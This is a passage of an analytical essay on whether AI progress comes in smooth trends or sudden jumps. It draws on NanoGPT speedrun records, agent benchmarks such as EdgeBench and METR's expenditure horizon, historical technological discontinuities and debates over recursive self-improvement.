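The excess comes from the early records. The first 20 steps account for 79 percent of the logarithmic gain, and METR found that most of them applied already published techniques. Once contestants had used up the published ideas, their progress was about as even as a random division. The largest of the next 56 steps made up 7 percent of the gain over those steps, compared with the 8 percent expected by chance. That step, record 62, gave the model extra information about pairs of neighbouring words.

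#### Where Muon fits

The most famous idea from the contest is Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan introduced with Jeremy Bernstein in October 2024, four months after the previous record. The change that an optimizer makes to a matrix of weights is often strong in a few directions and weak in the others, and Muon evens out the strengths before applying the change. Doing this exactly would take too long, so Muon approximates it with a few matrix multiplications. Jordan estimates that the model then learns about 1.5 times as much from the same text and takes less than 2 percent more time to do so.

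Muon's own record accounts for 7 percent of the logarithmic gain. But records 4 and 6 improved Muon and spread its work across the processors. Counting all three records as one idea raises Muon's share to 14 percent, or 26 percent if the gain is measured in minutes. Before the contest, Jordan had worked out many of Muon's details in a speedrun on CIFAR-10 photographs and had taken the fast approximation from a draft by Bernstein and Laker Newhouse.

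METR calls Muon a "breakthrough", meaning a new research contribution that others widely adopted. Large models such as GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 later used it. This definition doesn't depend on the size of the step. Muon's record cut the time by 21 percent, less than the 30 percent cut in record 12, which came mainly from switching to a newly released library.

METR used Claude Code to help sort all the records by how hard each idea was to see. Ideas it rated shallow or moderate, such as changing a setting or adapting a known schedule, produced a combined 21-fold speedup. The deep ideas and the breakthrough account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. METR also sorted the records by the origin of the idea. Techniques that contestants imported directly sped up training 6.7-fold, adapted ones 3.0-fold, and ideas invented within the contest 1.6-fold. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention,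 compared with a third of the later ones.

These figures may undervalue inventions, because somebody also had to invent the imported techniques outside the contest. METR estimated in July 2026 that each 1 percent speedup had cost about 200 dollars in human labour before record 19 and about 2,500 dollars afterwards.

#### What the leaderboard leaves out

A leaderboard contains only successes and pools the work of many people, so its curve is not comparable to one agent's run. METR interviewed two prolific contestants, who said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One of them spent about three days trying roughly 30 ideas. Only one worked, a new attention mechanism that cut the record by 3.1 percent. A plot of those three days alone would show a long plateau and a single step that accounts for 100 percent of the improvement.

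The size of a record is also only weakly related to the hours that went into it. Of six records that METR asked about in detail, one took 5 hours and brought 1.3 percent, and another took 16 hours and brought 0.3 percent.

Even the pooled record stayed close to three minutes for about half a year after January 2025. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes behind the drop that followed. Together they saved roughly 28 seconds, and the largest saved about 4 seconds each.

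### The 83 percent step

In July 2026, METR noted that no record since number 19 had contributed more than 8 percent. Two later records broke the pattern.

One cut the time from 67.56 seconds to 39.9. It counts as a single step on the leaderboard but combined at least six changes, including a new set of optimizers, a shallower network and arithmetic that needs less compute. The other, Brunborg's own, cut the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. Brunborg points out that this is a larger proportional improvement than all the records since the start of 2025 combined.

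The method lets the model look up how phrases usually continue. Language models learn little from a passage they have seen only a few times, yet ordinary text is full of phrases that recur only now and then. Brunborg used the computer's CPUs, which had been mostly idle during training, to build a table from 37 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. For each short sequence of tokens, the table lists what usually comes next. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

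The test text includes passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that appear one to five times in those 37 billion tokens. On passages like these, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, compared with 0.03 to 0.19 for Brunborg's. Most of the gain comes from more ordinary material, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

On a logarithmic scale, this step accounts for 30 percent of the total improvement from 45 minutes. If that improvement were divided at random into 92 steps, the largest would account for 5 to 6 percent. Measured in minutes, this step's share is 1.2 percent, because the time had already fallen to 40 seconds. No other step's share in this report depends as much on the choice of scale.

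The human record therefore looked even for two years before a jump larger than any earlier one, which the sizes of the earlier steps gave no reason to expect. The change behind that jump may also be less useful elsewhere than Muon was. Its table covers about 50 times as much text as the 0.73 billion tokens the contest's model trained on in early 2025. A large commercial model has already trained on far more text than the table covers, so the hints would presumably help it less.

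### Records by AI agents

The official history up to April 2026 credits four records jointly to an AI agent and a person. All four came from systems that companies built specifically for research or optimization.

| Record | System | Change | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | Communication between processors, control of skip connections | 1.2% |
| 60 | Locus | Merged several calculations of the loss into one | 0.9% |
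| 69 | Aster | Better use of memory | 0.5% |
| 72 | Station | Higher final learning rate, shorter texts early on | 1.3% |

The average step from record 22 to record 77 saved 1.3 percent, so the agents' records saved slightly less than usual. METR rated none of them deep, but found them hard to tell apart from a random sample of recent human records. Nobody has disclosed how many attempts failed before these records, how much computation the agents used, or how closely people directed them. Station did find that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, which people had missed for months.

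At least one later result came from an AI system. Wang (2026) announced in June that the developer Recursive had lowered the time from 79.7 seconds to 77.34. Brunborg's list goes directly from 79.2 seconds to 76.26, so the result may have entered the list under a different time or not at all.

In the version of the contest that counts training steps, Prime Intellect's agents were ahead of the human record in May, with 2,930 steps against 2,990. The company's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports that people were ahead again by August.

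### Language models since 2012

Over a longer period, the improvement of language models looks far more concentrated. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which ideas had made training more efficient. They started from an earlier estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms had cut the computation needed to reach the same result by a factor of 22,000.

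The researchers removed one component at a time from a small modern network and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move to modern networks, reduced it by less than a factor of ten at this small scale, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

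The missing part depended on the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extended this trend to the amounts of computation used in 2023, and did the same for Chinchilla scaling, a later change that corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training text.

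| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 budgets | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Smaller improvements together | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The three factors multiply to about 3,360, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Better data or a long tail of small ideas could account for it. If small ideas accounted for all of it, the Transformer's share would fall from 72 to 59 percent, still far above the share of any step in the speedrun.

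The extrapolation is the weak point, because the largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters, tiny by 2023 standards, and a small error in the slope of the trend becomes a large error at the scale of 2023 models. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the measured difference in slope by 25 percent in either direction, the two big changes still made up most of the gain they could explain, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

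Their experiments also show why dividing a gain among ideas is hard. Multiplying the separate effects of the changes they tested predicts a 21.7-fold gain over the LSTM, but combining the changes gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Their effects partly overlap, so the gain from each change depends on which others are already in place.

#### Why the speedrun looks different

The speedrun began with a Transformer, so any gain from that invention came before the 45-minute baseline and can't appear as a step. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in Safdar and Saadeldin's run, which looked ordinary once the missing layer was in place.

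The contest also fixes the scale of the training run, so an idea that helps a little in a small run and enormously in a large one will show up as a small step or not at all. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of ideas that make small models worse and large ones better, which would fail in a speedrun.

A dominant idea need not produce a sudden jump in the field's progress either. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 computing budgets and grew as budgets did. One invention can keep adding gains for years this way, so the field's progress looks smooth even though most of it comes from a single source. The speedrun measures how large each improvement was when it was introduced, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measure how much an idea eventually contributed.

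### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked how often technologies in general have improved in sudden jumps. It measured each advance by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. Suppose a trend has been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If a new machine reaches 800, that is 100 years of progress at the old rate in only five years, so the advance came 95 years early.

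AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Ten events moved a trend more than a century ahead of its earlier pace and clearly departed from its earlier pattern. On average, such jumps made up 14 percent of a trend's total progress, or 16 percent on a logarithmic scale. In the trends that had at least one, they made up 38 percent.

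Nuclear weapons are the extreme case. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives per unit of weight rose from half to twice that of TNT, and in 1945 it reached about 4,500 times that of TNT. If the series ends there, this one step accounts for 85 percent of the gain, even on a logarithmic scale.

Other jumps had more ordinary causes. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that aeroplanes had been getting faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly far enough. In 1919 one crossed about four times as fast as the best ocean liner, so years of gradual gains appeared in the record as a single jump.

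The 14 percent is probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts picked trends that somebody expected to contain a jump. A follow-up, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, examined 50 technologies and found big jumps in 12. It offers a guess that about four of the 50, or 8 percent, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, and says even that may be too many. In AI Impacts' own sample, 32 percent of the trends passed.

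The two AI trends in the sample were smooth. Chess programs improved so regularly that a four-year lead over the trend in 2008 stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that many people remember as a turning point, was only a few years ahead of its trend, though that trend was very short.

Jumps were more common in features such as the size of ships than in measures of how well a product did its main job. Perhaps progress is smoother when many people work directly on improving one number, as they do in the speedrun. Grace lists this hypothesis as still to be tested, and Brunborg's record is now evidence against it.

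Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. In superconductors, for example, the temperature record rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.4 after a new class of ceramic materials appeared in 1986. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a large step often starts a period of faster progress, whereas many agents' runs plateau for a long time after an early success.

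### People and agents on the same budget

The shape of a person's progress matters most when compared with an agent's on the same problem. In the early comparisons, RE-Bench (a 2024 test of research engineering) and PaperBench (a year later), agents were ahead of human experts on small budgets and behind on large ones. Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model predicts this pattern.

METR measures that pattern in dollars with the expenditure horizon, the budget at which the two curves cross. For its July 2026 estimates, METR started six models from record 78 of the speedrun (85.56 seconds) and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days. Each agent had 32 GPUs, and experiments accounted for most of the cost.

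The agents' recorded curves overstated their gains. When METR repeated the measurements, the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. Claude Opus 4.8 had a real gain of about 1.5 percent and GPT-5.5 had one of about 1 percent, equal to one or two typical human records. Their horizons were $3,300 and $2,300, respectively.

Those dollar figures depend heavily on the cost of human progress, which METR could estimate only roughly. If people needed $1,000 for each 1 percent instead of $2,500, Claude Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120. If they needed $10,000, it would rise to $14,400.

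Neither of the two better runs depended on one large step. METR lists the main changes each agent made, with an estimate, made before the repeat measurements, of what each was worth. The largest of Claude Opus 4.8's four useful changes made up between a third and two fifths of its total improvement, and the largest of GPT-5.5's five made up about 30 percent. Both shares are smaller than a random division would give on average, which is 52 percent for four changes and 46 percent for five. But the agents made very little progress, mostly by adjusting settings. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its program, and the contest's maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

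The maintainer would have accepted about 70 percent of the ideas and particularly liked a faster way of loading data that GPT-5.5 found by timing each part of the training. The rejected ideas included stopping training as soon as the loss reached the target, which works only in this contest.

Newer models have since overtaken people at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested this skill separately from running the experiments. A model or a human expert designed each experiment and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for both. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the experimental computation of the best attempt by any of 24 recruited experts. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

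Epoch AI's *InnovationEval*, from the same month, tests invention, where agents were far behind people. They reached at most 15 percent of the gain from one method that people had invented. A single method is a narrow basis for comparison, but the two results are compatible. An agent that chooses experiments well gets more small gains from a budget, but it may still miss the idea that would have produced a larger gain than all of them combined.

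## What do jumps in single runs mean for forecasts of AI progress?

Forecasts of AI progress are mostly about laboratories and the whole field, where progress can be smooth even if every individual run jumps. *EdgeBench* found both patterns in the same data. Over about 38,000 hours of runs, the average score followed the paper's S-shaped formula with a mean R² of 0.998, and longer runs of 28 and 72 hours fitted it nearly as well. But the curves for single tasks included long plateaus and abrupt rises.

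One of those runs shows how uneven progress could be. An agent using GPT-5.5 had 12 hours to reproduce the published analysis of the first gravitational wave detected. Its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over 224 submissions, 27 of which raised it by at least 0.1 points. The largest jump came in the fifth hour, when five useful changes raised a component worth 30 percent of the score from 64.2 to 89.0. That added about 7.4 points, or 31 percent of the total gain. Small repairs in the final hours raised another component from about 47 to 95, which added about 7.2 points. The jump stands out far more on a plot of the run, although the repairs added nearly as much.

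### Two explanations of the same smooth curve

The EdgeBench formula is simpler as a fraction of the highest attainable score:

x(t) = 1 / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here t_mid is the time the average takes to reach half the ceiling, and β is how steeply it climbs. If t_mid is one hour and β is 1, the average reaches 50 percent of the ceiling after one hour, 67 percent after two, 80 percent after four and 92 percent after twelve.

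The ByteDance team explains the formula with a theory it calls frontier expansion. A task consists of many small units of score, connected in a network, and each unit the agent has earned helps it earn the neighbouring ones. A working test program, for example, makes it easier to find the next bug. The pace then depends on how much the agent already has to build on and on how much is left to earn. In the simplest version, it is proportional to the product of the two:

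dx / d(log t) = β · x · (1 − x)

Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little is left to improve. The equation uses the logarithm of time because the team assumes that each new level of difficulty multiplies the amount the agent has to search, so equal advances in difficulty take two hours, then four, then eight. Solving the equation gives the formula above.

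The theory allows for jumps, since a task with only a few units can have long plateaus and sudden rises. The team also expects the formula to fail under some conditions, such as when tasks contain strong bottlenecks or reach the halfway point at very different times.

The close fit is weak evidence for this theory, however. Three other S-shaped curves fitted the data almost as well, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points compared with 0.390 for the chosen formula. A much simpler account also leads to the same formula, one in which every run makes a single jump from zero to its ceiling, as in the earlier example of 134 runs. If the jump times follow the log-logistic distribution, a standard waiting-time distribution, then the fraction of runs that have jumped by time t is 1 / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β). The average score is that fraction times the ceiling, which is the EdgeBench formula.

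A real set of 402 such runs (three for each of 134 tasks) would deviate from the formula by about a point. Fitting the formula's three constants would reduce that deviation, so the small errors in the EdgeBench fits don't rule out this account either.

The two accounts agree because the average score doesn't depend on whether an agent earns points together or separately. The average at any time is the sum, over all the points in a task, of the chance that the agent has earned that point by then. Since the largest step's share depends entirely on which points the agent earns together, a smooth average gives no information about that share, however high its R².

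The average can also show diminishing returns when no single run has them. In the example with a t_mid of one hour, half of the runs jump in the first hour, a sixth in the second and fewer in every later hour. The average flattens even though each run makes its whole gain in one jump. A run still at zero after eight hours has a one in ten chance of jumping in the next hour, and if it jumps, it gains as much as any other run.

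The spread between runs can show whether they improve in one jump or in many small steps. If every run on a task jumps once from 0 to 100, half of the runs are at 0 and half at 100 when the average is 50, so the standard deviation is 50 points. If each run instead makes 25 equal steps at independent times, the standard deviation at the same average is only 10 points. EdgeBench has three runs for each model and task, which is too few to estimate the spread on one task, but an analyst could pool the estimates over many tasks.

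Another EdgeBench experiment tested whether long runs do better only because they give an agent more chances to get lucky. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 either worked for 12 hours without a break or made six fresh two-hour attempts, of which only the best counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points and the restarts 36.1. If an agent were only waiting for a jump that was equally likely in every hour, the two would have done equally well. The earlier work must therefore have helped on these tasks, though part of the gap may be the time each fresh attempt spent building a working solution again. But a run can build on its earlier work and still make most of its gain in one large step.

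### Forecasting one run and forecasting many

The forecasting tests by Zhao and colleagues, on agent runs from 13 public sources, show how much the difference between single runs and groups matters in practice. They measured forecasts with a skill score:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of predicting no further change)

They averaged the ratio of errors over runs and tasks with a geometric mean, so that a few huge ratios wouldn't dominate. A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast as accurate as repeating the last value scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0. The forecasters saw at most the first fifth of a run.

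| Target | Forecaster | Skill | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of a single run | GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.11 | −0.45 to 0.17 |
| Rest of a single run | Claude Opus 5 | −0.05 | −0.26 to 0.14 |
| Rest of a single run | LC-PFN, a statistical curve fitter | −0.08 | −0.21 to 0.06 |
| Median final score of all runs on a task | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.55 |
| Median final score of all runs on a task | Claude Opus 5 | 0.34 | 0.08 to 0.52 |

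The same two language models scored 0.66 and 0.70 when they forecast loss during language model pretraining, so they can extrapolate a curve that is smooth enough. When GPT-5.6 Sol forecast agents' runs, its error rose by 27 percent if it also saw the task description and the configuration. Its forecasts were just as accurate with the configuration of a run on a different task as with the correct one.

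This failure suggests that the first fifth of a run rarely shows whether a plateau will end. It doesn't prove that the runs make large jumps, because predicting no change is also hard to beat when a run has stopped improving for good, and many agents' runs stop improving early. The intervals are also wide enough that the forecasts may have modest skill.

For groups of runs, the language models scored 0.33, which only matched a simple statistical baseline based on how the best of several random draws grows with the number of draws. The models ranked tasks by remaining improvement more accurately with more runs. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rank correlation rose from 0.42 with two runs per task to 0.63 with eight.

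### When a laboratory's progress would be smooth

A laboratory builds the useful results of its runs into its next model and discards the rest. Its progress therefore doesn't follow the average of its runs, and may not be as smooth as the EdgeBench averages. It would still be smooth if the laboratory ran many independent searches and could combine their results, and if the gains also appeared in much larger models.

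A hypothetical laboratory has 400 runs searching in parallel, each with a one in 20 chance per week of finding a change that speeds up training by 0.1 percent. A single run would take 20 weeks on average to find one, but the laboratory as a whole would find about 20 a week, usually between 16 and 24. If all the gains added up, training would become about 2 percent faster every week.

That regularity depends on the runs being independent. In the *AutoScientists* test, five of six separate agents found the same first improvement. If 20 runs each find a 0.1 percent improvement, the total gain is about 2 percent if the improvements are different and add up, but only 0.1 percent if they are all the same. A new model can also enable hundreds of runs to make the same kind of jump in the same week. Running many searches also doesn't smooth out progress when finds differ greatly in size. Brunborg's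 record, which cut the time in the nanoGPT speedrun by 83 percent, would equal about 90 weeks of progress at 2 percent a week.

If the gains can't be combined, the laboratory benefits only from its best find. The 400 runs then amount to one search with 400 times as many tries, which also advances in jumps. Under blind search, going from 100 tries to 40,000 raises the expected number of new bests only from about 4 to about 10. Real gains usually combine in part. Karpathy's 20 changes worked together on a larger model, but in tests by Gundlach and colleagues, a set of changes combined gave little more than a third of the gain implied by their separate effects.

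Somebody also has to check a finding before building on it. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of coding agents a topic but no ideas. Within weeks, the agents produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but they estimate that checking everything would take them months.

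A laboratory in that position would advance only as fast as its reviewers could approve finds. If they can approve five a week and the laboratory produces 20, five go into the model and 15 join the backlog. Progress would be slower but quite regular, whether individual runs improved in jumps or in small steps. AI laboratories probably have a milder version of this problem, because they can use an automatic score to reject most bad changes to a training program, while no single score separates good theoretical papers from useless ones.

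The gains also have to hold at larger scale, and there is less evidence for this than for the other conditions. Agents mostly experiment on small models because these take less compute. If small experiments predict the results of large ones well, more agents will produce more progress. If they don't, the laboratory has to test ideas in training runs close to the size of its leading models, and it has enough compute for only a few of those.

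Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how far research labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They used a standard economic formula:

research output = (a · C^ρ + (1 − a) · L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

C is computing power for research, L is labour, a sets their relative weight, and ρ determines how easily one can replace the other. Suppose the two have equal weight and AI agents multiply labour by 100 while computing power stays fixed. With ρ at 0.5, output rises about 30-fold. With ρ at −1, output can't double, however many agents the laboratory adds.

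Whitfill and Wu found that labour and computing power are substitutes (positive ρ) in the basic version of the model, but complements (negative ρ) when they accounted for the growing size of leading AI models. The data therefore don't show whether large numbers of agents could keep up fast progress without large numbers of new chips. If labour and computing power are complements, progress would also be less even, because a few expensive tests would determine which of many small gains count.

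People outside the laboratory will see jumps even if the research advances steadily, because a company releases months of changes together in one model.

### A jump that changed the trend

The field's curve combines many runs and many laboratories, but it still contains jumps. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a clear jump around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. For each of four measures of AI capability, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to data up to a given date and checked how well each predicted the following six months.

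On three of the measures, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. The reasoning models began at a higher level, and their line rose two to three times as fast. These measures were an index that combines many benchmarks, an index of mathematics tests, and METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half of the time. (Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon.)

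On the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, a single straight line fit best. This may be because models get only five attempts and no outside tools on WeirdML, and companies have not trained them for that kind of work. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change.

A faster trend soon matters more than the jump that came with it. Suppose an index was rising by 6 points a year, then jumped by 6 points and began to rise by 15 a year. After two years, the jump accounts for 6 extra points and the faster trend for 18. The largest-step measure would count only the jump. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Transformer, whose advantage over older networks grew with the size of the training run.

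Forecasters who extended the earlier line would have missed the change in pace, however smooth that line was. Extending the new line is also risky. Epoch AI warns that several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so it can't say whether progress changed pace once or is still speeding up. It also can't isolate the cause, because companies began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at about the same time. The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

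### Will better AI speed up its own improvement?

The most important disagreement among forecasters is about feedback, the extent to which better AI speeds up AI research and so leads to still better AI.

Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, in which agents can reach only the low apples, gives a reason to expect the effect to be limited. If a new AI model raises the reachable share of the tree from 50 to 55 percent, its agents have only that extra 5 percent left to pick, and running more of them, or running them for longer, doesn't raise that limit. Progress from agents then depends mainly on how often better models appear. A tenth agent is also worth much less than a tenth person, because the other nine agents have already picked most of what it could reach.

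The EdgeBench averages fit this description fairly well. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points after two hours, gained 6.7 in the next two, and gained only 0.4 in the last two of its twelve hours. A better model helped more than extra time. GPT-5.5 reached 42.1 points in four hours, while its predecessor GPT-5.4 reached only 39.3 after twelve, though service problems during the later hours may have lowered GPT-5.4's score.

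Newer models also improve faster. The team chose 18 tasks on which all models began with similar scores and measured the gain in the first two hours. That gain grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and the team's fit to the leading models shows it doubling about every three months. This pace can't continue for long on a scale that ends at 100, but it shows how quickly each generation increased what agents could do in a fixed time.

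The model's weak point is that its tree is fixed, while new discoveries can create new opportunities for agents. Some agents also stall much later than they would under the model. In the nanoGPT speedrun, half of Claude Fable 5's gain came after its first day.

Economists approach the question by asking how strong the feedback from better models to faster research is. In a research note on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which two of its researchers wrote with seven other economists, METR explains that some people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean any such feedback, while others mean feedback strong enough to make growth accelerate by itself. The paper therefore splits the feedback loop into separate effects and examines whether their combined strength is enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

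A simplified version of the loop shows why its strength, r, matters so much. Suppose AI makes research 10 percent faster, and the better models that result add a further 10r percent, then 10r² percent, and so on. If r is below 1, the total speedup is 10 / (1 − r) percent, which is 12.5 percent when r is 0.2 and 100 percent when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit.

According to the METR note, the most uncertain link is the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress. The note lists several reasons why an acceleration could fade, including shortages of data, computing power and experiments. The researchers find none of them overwhelming and conclude that nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration. But they call their estimates of the paper's parameters very loose and a first draft.

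In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technology writer and novelist Ramez Naam reads the current data more sceptically. He estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, which would put r between 0.1 and 0.2 in the simplified version above. He argues that progress gets harder, that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and he points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

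Naam also sees no sign of runaway acceleration. This is compatible with Epoch AI's result, since two straight lines represent one change of pace rather than a pace that keeps rising.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, depicts much stronger feedback. AI agents speed up one leading company's research, and the resulting better models speed it up further. During 2027, AI goes from automating programming to surpassing people at nearly every task.

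None of these arguments about feedback depends on whether the gains in single runs come from many small steps or a few large ones. A laboratory that improves by an average of 2 percent a week gets the same feedback either way. The arguments differ on how much AI speeds up research now and how much of that speedup turns into better models.

#### What research output can show

Direct measurements from inside laboratories should help, but they are hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, tracks how much the company's researchers use coding agents, how they divide their time, and measures of output, including lines of code, experiments and a capability index. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports the main results. Agents completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79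 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. Some researchers' agents cost up to $23,000 a day.

If agents did 46 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go at most 1.85 times as fast (1 / 0.54). By the same calculation, the limit would be about 4.8 for checks on training runs and 1.3 for the inference code. A project that needs all three kinds of work would be limited mostly by the inference code. The calculation is only a rough guide, because a success rate on tasks is not the same as a share of researchers' working time, and people also have to find and repair the failures.

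Counts of activity are an even weaker measure of progress. METR cites Anthropic's report that its Mythos model led staff to merge eight times as much code, but warns that nobody knows how to convert code into research productivity. The model's documentation describes a survey of 18 people, four of whom thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the tools around it. METR finds such answers useful but difficult to turn into a rate of acceleration.

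Tests have so far found little feedback from AI-made improvements to further ones. In the *AIDE²* experiments, an improved research agent was no better than a human-built one at making further improvements. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes from early InnovationEval evidence that it cannot. Both results cover particular models on particular tasks, and a model that chooses experiments well may speed up a laboratory without inventing anything. But they suggest that rapid growth in code and experiments could overstate how much AI is contributing to better AI.

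### How the shape changes the uncertainty

Whether progress comes from many small advances or one large one affects the uncertainty of a forecast much more than its average. Suppose a milestone will take two years on average and needs either 100 small advances or one rare insight. Each advance arrives at random, and the search for the next one starts when the last search succeeds. The table shows how the chances change with the number of advances.

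| Advances needed | Middle 80% of arrival times | Chance within one year | Chance of taking over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 to 4.6 years | 39% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.7 to 3.5 years | 19% | 6% |
| 10 | 1.2 to 2.8 years | 3% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 1.7 to 2.3 years | almost 0 | almost 0 |

If progress depends on single breakthroughs, a milestone is more likely to arrive early and also more likely to arrive late. Someone who confidently expects it in a particular year must believe that it depends on many separate advances, or that the remaining insights are easy to find. For example, the timeline in *AI 2027* could be fairly reliable, once the pace of progress is known, if replacing the best researchers takes only more of the improvements that agents and people already make regularly. If it takes an idea nobody has had, the same average pace would be consistent with a much wider range of dates.

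The example assumes that the forecaster knows the average waiting time. A few months of data are enough to estimate it for small advances, but no such data exist for an insight that has never occurred, so the real uncertainty is greater than the table shows.

Naam's conclusion depends on the shape of progress in a different way, because he estimates the strength of the feedback loop as it is now. Many small gains in efficiency would leave the loop about as strong as it is, but a breakthrough could change its strength, and Naam says he remains open to that possibility. For example, an agent that could review other agents' work as reliably as an expert would remove the backlog that Gusev and Bernal Neira describe. A method that made small experiments predict large ones accurately would relieve the shortage of computing power.

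The shape of progress also determines how much warning people would get. At 2 percent a week, training becomes twice as fast in about 35 weeks, which gives a company or a government time to notice and respond. One step the size of Brunborg's would make it six times as fast in a day. Nothing in the speedrun's earlier records suggested that such a step was coming, so a safety plan based on extending the recent trend would have failed at that point. How large a safety margin to keep depends on the largest step that could plausibly occur, and a smooth average of past runs provides almost no evidence about that.
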